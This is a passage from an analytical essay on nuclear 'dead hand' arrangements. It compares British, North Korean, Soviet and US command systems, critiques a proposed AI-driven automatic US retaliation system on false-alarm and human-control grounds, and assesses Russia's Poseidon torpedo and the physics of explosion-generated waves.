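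A British submarine's captain and several of his officers, acting together, could launch its missiles without a code from London. The letter contains the commander's instructions, but he and his crew still have to carry them out. They could ignore an order to retaliate, and nobody would be left to make them obey.

An enemy knows that the letters exist but not what is in them. A prime minister who privately thinks retaliation would be pointless can write "do not fire" without weakening the public threat. With a machine set to retaliate, this would be possible only if someone secretly disabled it.

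### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea has concentrated nuclear authority in its leader, Kim Jong Un, which gives its enemies a strong reason to target him. South Korea has a strategy for targeting him with conventional precision strikes, called Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation. A second strategy, Kill Chain, is for destroying the North's missile launchers before they can fire.

On 8 September 2022 North Korea's parliament adopted a new law on nuclear forces. Article 3 puts them under Kim's "monolithic command" and creates a state nuclear forces command organization, whose members he appoints. It also provides that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately to destroy the hostile forces" if an attack endangers the "command and control system over the state nuclear forces". The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* reproduces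 this wording from the state news agency's English text. The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance", a phrase quoted in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

This trigger is much looser than the American or Soviet ones. The attack does not have to be nuclear, and the command system only has to be in danger. A conventional missile aimed at a headquarters could be enough, even if Kim survived and could still give orders.

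Analysts disagree about what "automatically" means. Lee Sangkyu, of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses in Seoul, thinks it probably refers to something like Perimeter. In *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), he says that reading the clause as delegating authority goes too far. But he expects North Korea to try to build a Perimeter-like system "in the long term", which implies that it may not have one yet, and he describes the country's early warning as weak.

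*Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), published by the North Korea website 38 North, interprets the law as a standing order. Kim would prepare or record an order in advance, and if an attack killed him or cut him off, officers would send it to units that already had their targets. The article cites a clause under which the command organization helps Kim from decision to execution. This implies that people stay involved, though the article doubts that surviving leaders are supposed to reconsider the plan. Ankit Panda, a nuclear weapons expert quoted in The Business Standard, suggested a third possibility, that a senior official would take over the power to authorize strikes.

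A standing order seems the most likely arrangement behind North Korea's law. Lee bases his comparison with Perimeter on the law's wording, and does not identify any sensors, tests or command rockets that would support it. The absence of a known test is not strong evidence against an automatic system, since American intelligence did not recognize Perimeter's test in 1984. But a prepared order needs much less technology, and suits a leader who does not want to share his authority while he is alive. North Korea could also benefit from declaring the law publicly even if the arrangements behind it were crude.

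A standing order can still cause an accident, because someone has to judge whether the command system is in danger, perhaps with poor information and broken communications. Jun Bong-geun, of the Korea National Diplomatic Academy, warns in APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that the clause greatly increases the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation. He adds that North and South Korea both plan to strike first if an attack seems imminent, so each could provoke the other to strike.

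### The constitutional change of 2026

North Korea added its nuclear policy to its constitution in 2023, and parliament revised the constitution again in March 2026. South Korea released the new text in May, and North Korea published it in November. Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, treats the North's publication as confirmation of the earlier reports. 38 North believes, in its *Quick Take* (2026), that the text combines several rounds of amendments, including some from 2024 to 2026, so some of the wording could be older than March.

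Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim. He "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces to the state nuclear command organization", according to the translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026). Elsewhere the institute writes that he "should" delegate it, which would make delegation a duty. The 38 North article and Kwon (2026), in *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers*, both use "may".

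Several news reports presented this as a new rule requiring an automatic strike if Kim died. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* attributed the rule to a revised Article 3 of the constitution, but the words it quoted are almost identical to those in the 2022 law. The translation by Pyongyang Examiner (2026), *Constitution of the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (2026)*, shows that Article 3 of the new constitution is about citizenship. The constitutional change concerns delegation, and the threat of an automatic strike was already more than three years old.

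The Institute for the Study of War considers the delegation clause new and suggests that North Korea wants mobile launchers in remote areas to remain usable if they lose contact with the capital. 38 North thinks the clause probably just makes existing war plans public. It says that the 2022 law already provided for launch authority to pass to others, although in an article that year it found nothing in the law to suggest this. The published texts cannot show which view is right, because a state can delegate in secret for years, as the United States did.

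Park Won-gon, a professor at Ewha Womans University whom Kwon quotes, said the new framework could let a nuclear response go ahead automatically if Kim were unable to decide. But Article 89 would permit others to launch only if Kim had delegated his authority beforehand. If he died in a surprise attack without doing so, his officers would have to rely on the 2022 law.

The timing suggests that fear of decapitation played a part. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* links the revision to two events earlier in 2026: the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in February. Those attacks came too late to explain the 2022 law, but they may have made Kim more eager to show that killing him would not stop nuclear retaliation.

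### The arrangements compared

The table includes Perimeter as most of the insiders described it. The answers about refusal are the least certain, because no one has had to use these arrangements in a nuclear war.

| Arrangement | What triggers it | Who acts | Can they refuse? | Does the adversary know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American predelegation, 1959 instructions | A confirmed nuclear attack and loss of contact with Washington | Senior commanders, then their crews | Commanders could choose not to act; crews would be disobeying an order | No; the documents became public in 1998 |
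| American airborne command posts | A launch order when ground posts cannot carry it out | Officers on the aircraft | Yes, by disobeying an order | Yes |
| Emergency Rocket Communications System, until 1991 | A decision to send a launch order by rocket | One crew fires the rocket; other crews fire the weapons | Yes, by disobeying an order at either stage | Yes, in outline |
| British letters of last resort | The commander's conclusion that the government is gone | The submarine's commander and crew | Yes in practice; the letter may also leave the choice to the commander | It knows the letters exist, but not their contents |
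| North Korea's 2022 law | An attack that endangers the nuclear command system | Probably officers with a prepared order | The law gives them no choice; their actual freedom is unknown | Yes; North Korea published the law |
| North Korea's 2026 constitution | Kim's decision to delegate | The state nuclear command organization | Unknown | Yes, but not whether Kim has delegated |
| Soviet Perimeter | Activation, then nuclear explosions and loss of contact | Duty officers in a bunker | Probably, though insiders disagreed about whether they would | Not during the Cold War |

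## The American proposals for an AI dead hand, examined as designs

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have proposed that the United States store the president's instructions for nuclear retaliation in a computer system that could carry them out without him. They first made the case in a 2019 article, "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'," on the national security website War on the Rocks. About five years later, they published a fuller design there, "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever," which appears to be their latest version.

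Both men know the existing system well. Lowther has taught courses on nuclear command and missile warning for the Air Force, and McGiffin, a retired colonel, was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology.

### The 2019 argument

Lowther and McGiffin start from the shrinking time it takes a nuclear attack to reach the United States. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have needed hours, and missiles cut that to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin expect newer Russian and Chinese weapons to cut it further, and warn that a president may have "at most, six minutes" to decide.

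Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND Corporation engineer who estimated that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies under its own power at around Mach 5, might strike six minutes after launch. Hypersonic glide vehicles launch on an ICBM, then manoeuvre through the atmosphere at close to Mach 20, which can hide their destination until the last few seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and by roundabout routes, and one Russian model fits inside an ordinary shipping container. Lowther and McGiffin think an enemy might use such missiles to knock out parts of the American command system before the main attack.

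They consider three responses before turning to AI. The first is for the United States to build a stronger second strike, for example by moving its land-based missiles from silos to trucks and trains. They accept that this might deter an attack, but it would require radically changing a modernization plan already due to cost $494 billion over ten years. The country would also have to absorb a first strike that could kill many Americans and perhaps their leaders.

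The United States could instead adopt preemption and attack as soon as intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Lowther and McGiffin call this "antithetical to American values", though they think it might be more acceptable than the destruction of American society.

Their third idea is to place nuclear missiles near rivals' borders and coasts, so that the rivals would also have only minutes to react. They believe shared fear led to negotiations before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and that it might do so again. They admit that the plan fails if a country such as China refuses to negotiate. It could also backfire, just as the Pershing missiles may have made Soviet leaders more anxious to finish Perimeter.

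The fourth option is an AI-based command system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack. AI would then detect an attack, select the approved response that suited it, and direct the forces to carry it out. Unlike Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions, this system would act on its own assessment of the incoming weapons.

Lowther and McGiffin were more cautious in 2019 than their title suggests. They wrote that AI was "no panacea", that it might ease the time problem only "to a small degree", and that whether the United States built such a system was not their "primary concern". They also recognized that a machine could not learn nuclear war by repetition, the way AlphaGo Zero had learned the board game Go, and they expected a narrow system to be easier to design than a general one.

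### How the later design would work

Their later article is much less cautious. By then China had begun a large nuclear expansion, Russia had invaded Ukraine and suspended its participation in the New START arms treaty, and North Korea was building up its arsenal. Lowther and McGiffin concluded that the United States needed a dead hand "more than ever".

The design builds on the Rational Behavior Model, which the Naval Postgraduate School developed for autonomous naval vessels. In that model, AI helps interpret sensor data, but planners make the top-level decisions beforehand by writing a list of scenarios and choosing what the vessel should do in each.

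The nuclear version would begin in peacetime, after a president's election. The president would meet with advisers, go through a "comprehensive set" of possible first strikes and choose a response to each. These choices would go into the system.

If sensors then picked up a possible attack, algorithms would perform separate tasks, such as judging whether an infrared signal came from an ICBM. Several algorithms of different designs would work on each task, and the system would pass their assessment to the next stage only if they all agreed. If they disagreed, a person would have to intervene.

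In manual mode, the system processes warning data and shows the president the response that best matches his peacetime choices, but he still decides. In automatic mode, it selects whichever of his chosen responses best fits the attack and authorizes the launch without a further decision from him. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary that any strike on the United States would bring an automatic reply.

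Lowther and McGiffin maintain that this avoids giving AI "decision-making authority" because the president has already chosen the responses. This is only partly true, because in automatic mode the machine would still decide whether an attack was happening and which of the president's scenarios it resembled. An error in either judgement could cause a mistaken launch. When its algorithms agreed, the system would be a fully automatic dead hand.

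The system could also launch while the president was alive and perhaps still consulting his advisers, because its automatic mode responds to incoming weapons and could act before the first warhead landed. Lowther and McGiffin do not describe any way for him to stop a response that the system has begun, or explain whether the officers in the missile fields would still have to turn their keys.

They write that Perimeter would treat lost contact with the leadership as a sign of decapitation and launch its command rockets. They leave out the explosion sensors and duty officers that most insiders described, which were Perimeter's main protections against a false alarm. The American design has no equivalent of either in automatic mode.

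### How much time AI could save

In a 30-minute attack, faster software can save time only within the 17 minutes or so when officers interpret the data, brief the president and wait for his decision. It cannot bring an ICBM within radar range any sooner or make silo missiles launch faster. Manual mode might give the president a few more of those minutes, while automatic mode would save the most time, but only by retaliating without his decision.

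The six-minute missile is harder to counter, but it must be launched close to its target. At Mach 5 and high altitude, a missile covers roughly 330 miles in six minutes. A ship or submarine off the Atlantic coast could hit Washington from that distance. American ICBM silos are on the northern Great Plains, hundreds of miles from any ocean, so the same missile would take longer to reach them. The main danger is therefore to the president, and a system that responded after losing contact with Washington would address that danger just as well as one that fired on warning.

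Stealthy cruise missiles create a different problem, because sensors may never detect them. Automating the launch decision does not help if there is no warning to act on. Better radar or a command post that survives the attack might help.

In *Whither Skynet?*, a reply to the first article, O'Brien (2019) denies that Russia's new weapons change the strategic balance at all. He points out that a glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary ICBM but slower over a long flight, which would give the president more time to respond. The president might not know exactly where the weapons would land, but would probably know how many were coming. O'Brien concedes that submarine-launched cruise missiles threaten Washington, but notes that they have done so for decades. He thinks Russia built its new weapons to get past American missile defences, as Vladimir Putin has openly said.

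O'Brien is persuasive about intercontinental weapons but less so about short-range ones. The United States has not necessarily solved a threat to Washington just because the threat is old. Still, Lowther and McGiffin need to show that recent weapons have made the old command system fail. To do that, they would have to estimate how much warning each of the faster missiles they list would leave.

### Whether submarines remove the need

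Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, made a simpler objection to Field (2019) for *Strangelove redux*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He said a country with a secure second strike can "probably absorb some of these variations in speed" because it can always retaliate later. O'Brien also notes that the United States always has ballistic missile submarines at sea, but says little more about them.

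Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike means the country has already suffered a first one. This is a fair point about the danger of waiting, but retaliating sooner would not save the cities under attack, because missiles already in flight would still land. A faster reply could save lives only if it destroyed weapons that the enemy had not yet fired, or if the threat of it prevented the attack.

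Submarines do not fully solve the problem of decapitation, because surviving crews still need an order. O'Brien suggests several cheaper ways to provide one. The United States could add mobile command posts and backup communications, or give its submarines letters of last resort, as Britain does. It could also restore mid-air refuelling to the next Air Force One so that the president could stay in the air longer. Unlike the AI design, these options leave the judgement to people and do not rely on recognizing an attack within minutes.

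The argument from submarines would weaken if an enemy learned to find them. Lowther and McGiffin do not claim that this has happened. If it did, the United States might want to fire its missiles before losing them, which would strengthen the case for launching on warning. But the case for letting a machine decide would still depend on whether the machine could reliably recognize an attack.

### What the algorithms would learn from

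Developers usually train AI on large numbers of examples. Horowitz told Field that an algorithm for nuclear warning would have to rely "entirely on simulated data", because no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles.

Lowther and McGiffin reply that the present warning system already collects abundant data that could train algorithms for particular tasks. They are probably right about some tasks. Countries regularly launch rockets into space and test missiles, so a program that recognizes a rocket's heat plume could learn from many real examples. But no real recording exists of a whole attack, with hundreds of missiles arriving together while an enemy jams radars, disables satellites and sends false signals. A program meant to recognize one would have to train on simulations, and it would learn their designers' guesses about what such an attack looks like.

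In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) concludes from experience with self-driving cars that real-world testing is essential for finding hidden faults, and that relying only on simulation for weapons AI could lead to "catastrophic oversights". She wants governments to build physical test ranges. A range could test parts of a nuclear warning system against real rockets and real jamming, but nobody can test the whole system against a real nuclear attack on the United States.

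O'Brien adds that data from a crisis may be much worse than the data an algorithm trained on. Before a war, an enemy has good reason to feed false information to American sensors. Once fighting begins, the enemy may destroy the satellites and communication links that supply the system, even in a conventional war. He takes up the comparison with Go, in which the position of every stone is certain, and notes that a nuclear command system would have to act on data that might be false.

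O'Brien admits that people would struggle with the same gaps, but a person who notices that the data look strange can ask for another source or decide to wait. An algorithm can do this only if its designers anticipated that kind of strangeness.

He does not oppose AI in intelligence work. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. American leaders had been planning to bomb and invade the island without that information. Software that made such connections quickly would have been extremely useful, and its mistakes would not have launched any weapons.

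### When five algorithms agree

Lowther and McGiffin guard against error mainly by requiring all the algorithms to agree. They compare this to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, an image from the psychologist James Reason. Every slice has holes, but if the holes are in different places, nothing can pass through the stack.

The proposals do not specify how many algorithms the system would use or how accurate they would be. Suppose there are five, and each wrongly reports an attack once in every 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong about the same case is 0.001 to the fifth power, or one in 10^15 (a thousand trillion).

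Suppose that 1 percent of these errors have a cause that affects all five algorithms. The chance of a joint error from that cause is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. This is ten billion times the previous figure, although each algorithm is as accurate as before.

| Assumption | Chance of a joint false alarm per case | Average interval at 1,000 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 1 in 10^15 | 1 trillion years |
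| 1 percent of errors have a shared cause | 1 in 100,000 | 100 years |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. The 1,000 cases are suspicious events the system has to assess. A false alarm would be less dangerous in manual mode, which the United States would presumably use most of the time. But a president would switch to automatic in a crisis, when deliberate deception and strange data are most likely.

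Adding more algorithms would barely help. A sixth would reduce the independent risk to one in 10^18 but leave the shared risk at one in 100,000. To reduce the shared risk, engineers would have to find and remove its causes. Using algorithms of different designs, as Lowther and McGiffin propose, should prevent one programming mistake from affecting all of them. Different designs would not help if all the algorithms received data from the same faulty satellite or were trained on the same flawed simulation, or if an enemy had worked out how to imitate an attack.

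The present system uses both infrared satellites and radar, which rely on different physics and so offer better protection than several programs reading the same signal. Lowther and McGiffin cite it as a model of redundancy, and their design could keep it. They also point out that none of about three dozen American nuclear weapons accidents since 1950 caused a nuclear detonation, which they credit to redundant safety features. That record is encouraging, but it concerns physical devices inside weapons and is too short to establish a very low failure rate. If a system completes *n* independent trials without an error, a common statistical rule puts its true error rate below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. For 36 accidents, that upper limit is about 8 percent.

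By the same rule, showing that the algorithms falsely agreed less than once in 100,000 cases would take about 300,000 realistic trials without a joint error. Simulations could provide that many trials, but they could not reveal mistakes in the simulation itself.

Requiring unanimity also makes it easier to miss a real attack. If each of five algorithms recognizes an attack 99.9 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one will miss it about 0.5 percent of the time. If damage and jamming reduce their accuracy to 95 percent, the figure rises to about 23 percent. When the algorithms disagree, the system would need a person to decide. After a successful decapitation, there might be nobody to ask, and Lowther and McGiffin do not explain what the system should do then. If it waits, it fails as a dead hand, and if it launches anyway, the unanimity rule no longer protects against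 a false alarm.

### An attack that fits no scenario

A president cannot prepare for every possible attack. Suppose planners describe each attack by six features: who launched it, how many missiles are coming, where they came from, what they are aimed at, what kind of weapon they carry, and how tense relations were beforehand. If each feature has only four possible values, there are 4^6, or 4,096, combinations. A president who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 680 hours.

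Because planners would have to group similar attacks together, the system picks the "closest" prepared response, and which one is closest depends on what they choose to measure. A president might, for example, have prepared one response to 200 Russian missiles aimed at American silos and another to a single North Korean missile aimed at Guam. If sensors then detected ten missiles heading for the East Coast from an unidentified submarine, the attack would be closer to the North Korean one in number but closer to the Russian one in its threat to the American mainland. Neither plan would help determine which country to strike if the submarine could be Russian, North Korean or Chinese.

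A simple matching rule would choose one of these plans anyway, because one scenario is always the closest match. Designers could make the system stop if no scenario was close enough, but it would then have to refer the decision to a person, as it does when the algorithms disagree. They would also have to set the threshold for a match, and that choice could determine whether the United States launched a nuclear attack on a country that had not attacked it.

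Some important information may not come from sensors. A foreign leader might telephone to say that a missile had been launched by accident or by a rebellious commander. The president's choices could also be years out of date, since he would make them soon after his election. In a real attack, he might find the massive response he had chosen unthinkable, or want one he had ruled out. A calm decision about an imagined attack may therefore be wrong for the real one, although Lowther and McGiffin would see some value in deciding in advance, because they worry that people make bad decisions under extreme stress.

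Manual mode deals with several of these problems because the president can reject the suggested response. But it also risks what Horowitz calls automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output. A president with minutes to decide might accept the option on the screen because it was there, especially if it came with a reminder that he had once approved it.

The peacetime meeting may be the most useful part of the design. Lowther and McGiffin complain that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would face the most important decision of their lives with no practice. Reviewing possible attacks with advisers and taking part in exercises would help, and neither requires AI or an automatic mode.

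### What the United States is doing with AI

The US government is using more AI around its nuclear forces, but officials have not announced anything like Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) expects the use of modern machine learning in NC3 to grow. Agahi thinks advances in AI could help early-warning systems process and verify information and present it to decision-makers.

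Nuclear uses of AI do not seem to be a high priority at the Pentagon for now. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a 2026 War on the Rocks interview, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, say these uses are "clearly taking a back seat", though they cite cybersecurity for NC3 as an example of continuing progress. The department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work, and has used it to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

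A program that looks for intruders in a communications network is very different from one that decides whether to retaliate, because operators can investigate a false alarm about an intruder before anyone considers a launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, makes a similar distinction. It identifies possible benefits in using AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance and to plan operations, but the first of its five principles for using AI is meaningful human control over nuclear decisions.

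STRATCOM's commanders have been enthusiastic about AI that helps people decide. General Anthony Cotton, who then led the command, said in October 2024 that advanced AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". He also stressed the need for a human decision, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*. Salem reported in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told STRATCOM's annual symposium in August 2026 that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while it modernized NC3 and all three branches of the nuclear forces. This does not establish which AI systems, if any, will become part of NC3.

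Correll shares some of Lowther and McGiffin's concern about time. In another speech that month, described in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, he warned that adversaries might use AI to enhance cyberattacks or speed up targeting in ways that leave less time for decisions. But he rates the present system much more highly than they do. In his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee before his confirmation in 2025, published as *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he called NC3 "assured, reliable, resilient, and credible across the full spectrum of conflict". This is weak evidence that its communications would work, because a nominee for the command would be unlikely to tell the Senate in public that they might fail. He also opposed lowering the alert level of the ICBMs, so the pressure to fire them before they are lost will remain.

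When the committee also asked whether the president should be the only person who can authorize or end the use of American nuclear weapons, Correll answered "Yes." The question was about limiting presidential power and did not mention AI. Lowther and McGiffin could claim that their system respects his answer, because the president would have selected every response in advance. Cotton's insistence on a human decision is harder to reconcile with automatic mode, unless a choice made in peacetime counts as the decision to launch. The United States has also pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use.

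A president would also have political reasons to refuse. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites a finding that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". It predicts that an elected leader who proposed letting AI make nuclear decisions would lose office. The figure measures trust in AI generally, so it cannot show how voters would react to a system that their president had programmed and could switch off. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that it may seem implausible for a president to choose nuclear responses in advance, but argue that nobody can know until a president has tried it.

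Even if a human makes the launch decision, AI can still have a large influence on it. The Pentagon already uses AI in intelligence analysis, and a president deciding whether an attack was likely, or whether a warning made sense, might rely on that analysis without knowing how much of it came from a machine. Neither Cotton's requirement for a human decision nor Correll's defence of presidential authority specifies how officers should check that analysis before it reaches the president.

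## Poseidon and Burevestnik: what tests and physics show about self-guiding nuclear weapons

Lowther and McGiffin would let a machine authorize a nuclear launch. Russia's Poseidon automates a later step, the journey to the target. It is an uncrewed underwater vehicle about as long as a railway carriage. It is designed to launch from a submarine, steer itself across an ocean under nuclear power and explode near an enemy's coast. Burevestnik, a Russian cruise missile with a nuclear engine, is meant to make a similar journey through the air.

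As far as outsiders know, a person has to order the launch of either weapon, but it is unclear whether anyone could call Poseidon back afterwards.

### A very large torpedo

Lemmer (2022), in *Poseidon*, a briefing from the Hertie School in Berlin, describes the Poseidon vehicle as about 25 metres long and up to 2 metres across, with a small reactor that gives it practically unlimited range. He estimates a maximum depth of 1,000 metres and a top speed of about 70 knots (130 km/h). An American Virginia-class submarine travels at around 25 knots and an ordinary torpedo at about 50. El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* gives a possible speed of 100 knots, which TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025) describes as a likely exaggeration.

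The Cyprus Mail, citing Russian media, reports that Poseidon is 20 metres long and 1.8 metres in diameter and weighs 100 tonnes. A cylinder of that size displaces only about 52 tonnes of seawater, so a 100-tonne vehicle would sink whenever it moved too slowly for its body and fins to hold it up. Either Poseidon is larger or lighter than reported, or it cannot hover in mid-water.

The idea dates to the 1950s, when Soviet engineers designed the T-15, a battery-powered nuclear torpedo for attacking American naval bases. They could not fit a reactor into it, which limited its range to 30 km, according to the Slovenian news report *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic* in Slovenske novice. The physicist Andrei Sakharov later proposed a nuclear-powered version, but by his own account the navy's leaders rejected it.

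### From a television leak to sea trials

Poseidon first appeared in public in 2015, when Russian television coverage of a meeting between Vladimir Putin and defence officials showed a page from a briefing book describing an "autonomous underwater vehicle" called Status-6. Lemmer thinks the leak looked staged, and some analysts at first suspected that the weapon was propaganda. Putin officially announced it in March 2018, along with Burevestnik and several other new weapons.

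Evidence that the programme was real then accumulated. In 2021 satellite images showed what seemed to be a test vehicle, or a stand-in of similar size, aboard a Russian special-purpose ship. US intelligence had counted at least 11 trials by the time Lemmer wrote. In January 2023 Russia's state news agency reported that the submarine Belgorod had ejected mock-ups of Poseidon, and a few days later that Russia had made the first batch of the weapons.

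The most important test reportedly took place on 28 October 2025. Putin announced it the next day while visiting wounded soldiers in a Moscow hospital. He said that a submarine had launched Poseidon with a booster engine and that, for the first time, the weapon's reactor had then started and driven it for a while. He gave no distance, speed or depth in the quoted remarks.

There is little outside evidence for the test. Thord Are Iversen, a Norwegian analyst who tracks ships and aircraft, found six unidentified vessels that day off Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago where Russia tests weapons. They were far from any civilian shipping route. TWZ saw few of the other signs it would expect, such as movements of Russian monitoring ships or NATO intelligence aircraft. *Русия започна изпитанията на "Хабаровск"* (2026), from the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg, reported that there was still no independent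 confirmation in August 2026. The ships' presence is consistent with a test but cannot show that a reactor ran underwater, so that claim still depends on Putin's word.

The submarines are much easier to verify. Belgorod, the world's longest submarine, entered service in July 2022. Most accounts say it can carry six Poseidons, although Dnes.bg reports only four launch tubes. Khabarovsk is the first submarine designed for the weapon from the start. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, reports that construction began in 2014, the navy expected delivery in 2020, and the shipyard launched it on 1 November 2025. Russian military blogs reported its first voyage on 17 August 2026, and a photograph on social media shows it leaving port. It will join the Pacific Fleet, and the shipyard has begun building a second submarine of the class, Orenburg.

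Russian officials do not claim that Poseidon is already on duty. In July 2026 Putin said that it was in the "final stages of development" (Sputnik, *Putin Calls for Decisive Action Against Attempts to Disrupt Russian Merchant Fleet*, 2026). In late October Vladimir Maltsev, the head of a Russian navy-support organization, said that Khabarovsk, the nuclear submarine that carries Poseidon, would enter service soon (Sputnik, *俄社会组织：“波塞冬”潜航器载具“哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇即将列装海军部队*, 2026).

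Other Russian experts expect a longer wait. *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese article from 凤凰网 that draws on the Russian newspaper Izvestia, puts the submarine's delivery one or two years away and Poseidon's first patrols some time before 2030. The state news agency announced a first batch of weapons in early 2023, so its reports of progress are a poor guide to when Poseidon will be ready.

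### How large is the warhead?

Estimates of Poseidon's explosive power range from 2 to 100 megatons. A megaton equals the energy of a million tons of TNT. In 2018, Russia's state news agency reported 2 megatons, citing an unnamed source, and Lemmer says most experts find this figure the most realistic. Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, said only that Poseidon could carry a "multi-megaton" warhead.

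The origin of the 100-megaton figure is unclear. One Russian newspaper claimed 200 megatons. In October 2025 Putin said that Poseidon's power exceeded that of Sarmat, Russia's newest heavy ICBM, but gave no number. No outsider has been able to examine a warhead, so a much larger one remains possible.

A 2-megaton explosion could destroy a port and much of the city around it. Russian commentators and some Western articles claim the weapon could do more, raising a wave that would sweep away a whole coastline.

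### The "radioactive tsunami"

Kaur (2023) opens *One nuclear-armed Poseidon torpedo could decimate a coastal city* by asking readers to imagine a radioactive tsunami approaching a beach. Maltsev said the explosion's shock wave could reach 200 metres, although it is unclear whether he meant height or distance.

American military researchers studied explosion waves for decades, partly because they had once feared this. Le Mehaute and Wang (1996) brought that work together for the US Defense Nuclear Agency in *Water Waves Generated by Underwater Explosions*. They explain that a large explosion pushes water aside and leaves a crater in the sea, which collapses and sends out rings of waves, as a pebble does in a pond. In one of their calculations, a 10-megaton explosion in deep water leaves a crater about 4 km in radius.

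They call underwater explosions "poor wave generators". In shallow water, typically no more than about 4 percent of the energy goes into waves, which would be 80 kilotons for a 2-megaton warhead.

The waves are also much shorter from crest to crest than those of a tsunami. Le Mehaute and Wang calculate that explosions of 1 to 50 megatons produce waves with crests about 40 to 80 seconds apart. At 50 seconds apart, the crests are roughly 4 km from each other in deep water. Large earthquakes move a far bigger area of seabed and can make waves more than 100 km long, which keep pushing water inland for many minutes.

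Explosion waves then shrink as they spread. In deep water, a wave that has travelled twice as far is half as high. When the waves reach the shallow continental shelf, they lose more energy to friction with the seabed. They also break once their height reaches roughly 0.78 times the depth of the water.

On the American East Coast, the seabed begins to rise more steeply close to shore, where the water is about 30 feet deep. The highest wave that can reach that point without breaking is about 0.78 × 30, or roughly 24 feet (7 metres). Le Mehaute and Wang estimate that the water would run up the shore to about this height, on top of a general rise in sea level near the beach. They compare the damage with that of large storm waves, which might wash over sand dunes. The wave would not destroy the coastline, but it could still badly flood low-lying neighbourhoods.

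A physicist named Richardson, quoted by Pulse Nigeria, is much more pessimistic and thinks 100-metre waves are possible because the rising sea floor would amplify them. Tsunamis do grow this way, but Le Mehaute and Wang's figures suggest explosion waves would grow little. At the edge of the shelf, where the water is about 100 metres deep, a wave with a 50-second period would be only 19 percent higher than in the deep ocean, and one with a 70-second period would be 38 percent higher.

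A 100-metre wave would also start to break in water about 128 metres deep (100 ÷ 0.78). Off South Carolina, where the shelf is about 60 nautical miles wide, that would happen far out to sea. San Francisco has less protection because its shelf is only about 6 nautical miles wide. A broken wave could continue toward the shore, though it would lose height as the water became shallower.

An explosion close to the beach can't make large waves, because shallow water limits the size of the crater, however powerful the warhead is. To make large waves, an attacker has to detonate the warhead in deep water, so far out that the waves lose most of their energy before they reach the city.

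Harbours are a partial exception because explosion waves can arrive at intervals that match the natural sloshing of the water in the basin. Even small waves from a distant explosion could then build up and break ships' moorings.

The calculations are also less certain for very large warheads. Le Mehaute and Wang had records from nuclear tests of up to 13.5 megatons. They warn that extrapolating from small chemical explosions to nuclear ones is probably a major source of error, but claim to have the right order of magnitude. In Business Insider's *A physicist says blowing up nuclear weapons in the ocean*, Greg Spriggs, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calls a bomb's energy "a drop in the bucket" compared with a natural tsunami's. He also told Pulse Nigeria that a 50-megaton weapon "could possibly induce a tsunami", but the tsunami claim has little support for a 2-megaton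 weapon.

Radioactivity is a more realistic danger. An explosion near the shore could throw up tons of seabed sediment, make it radioactive and drop it on nearby areas. Richardson considers Los Angeles and San Diego especially vulnerable because their prevailing winds blow inland. Lemmer also expects heavy local fallout, though he thinks an ordinary nuclear warhead exploding above a city would probably destroy more of it.

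### Eighty hours to the target

Poseidon is fast for an underwater vehicle but very slow for a nuclear weapon. If a submarine launched it 8,000 km from its target, it would take 80 hours to arrive at 100 km/h, while an ICBM needs about half an hour. The table shows how the travel time changes with speed.

| Speed | Time to travel 8,000 km |
|---|---|
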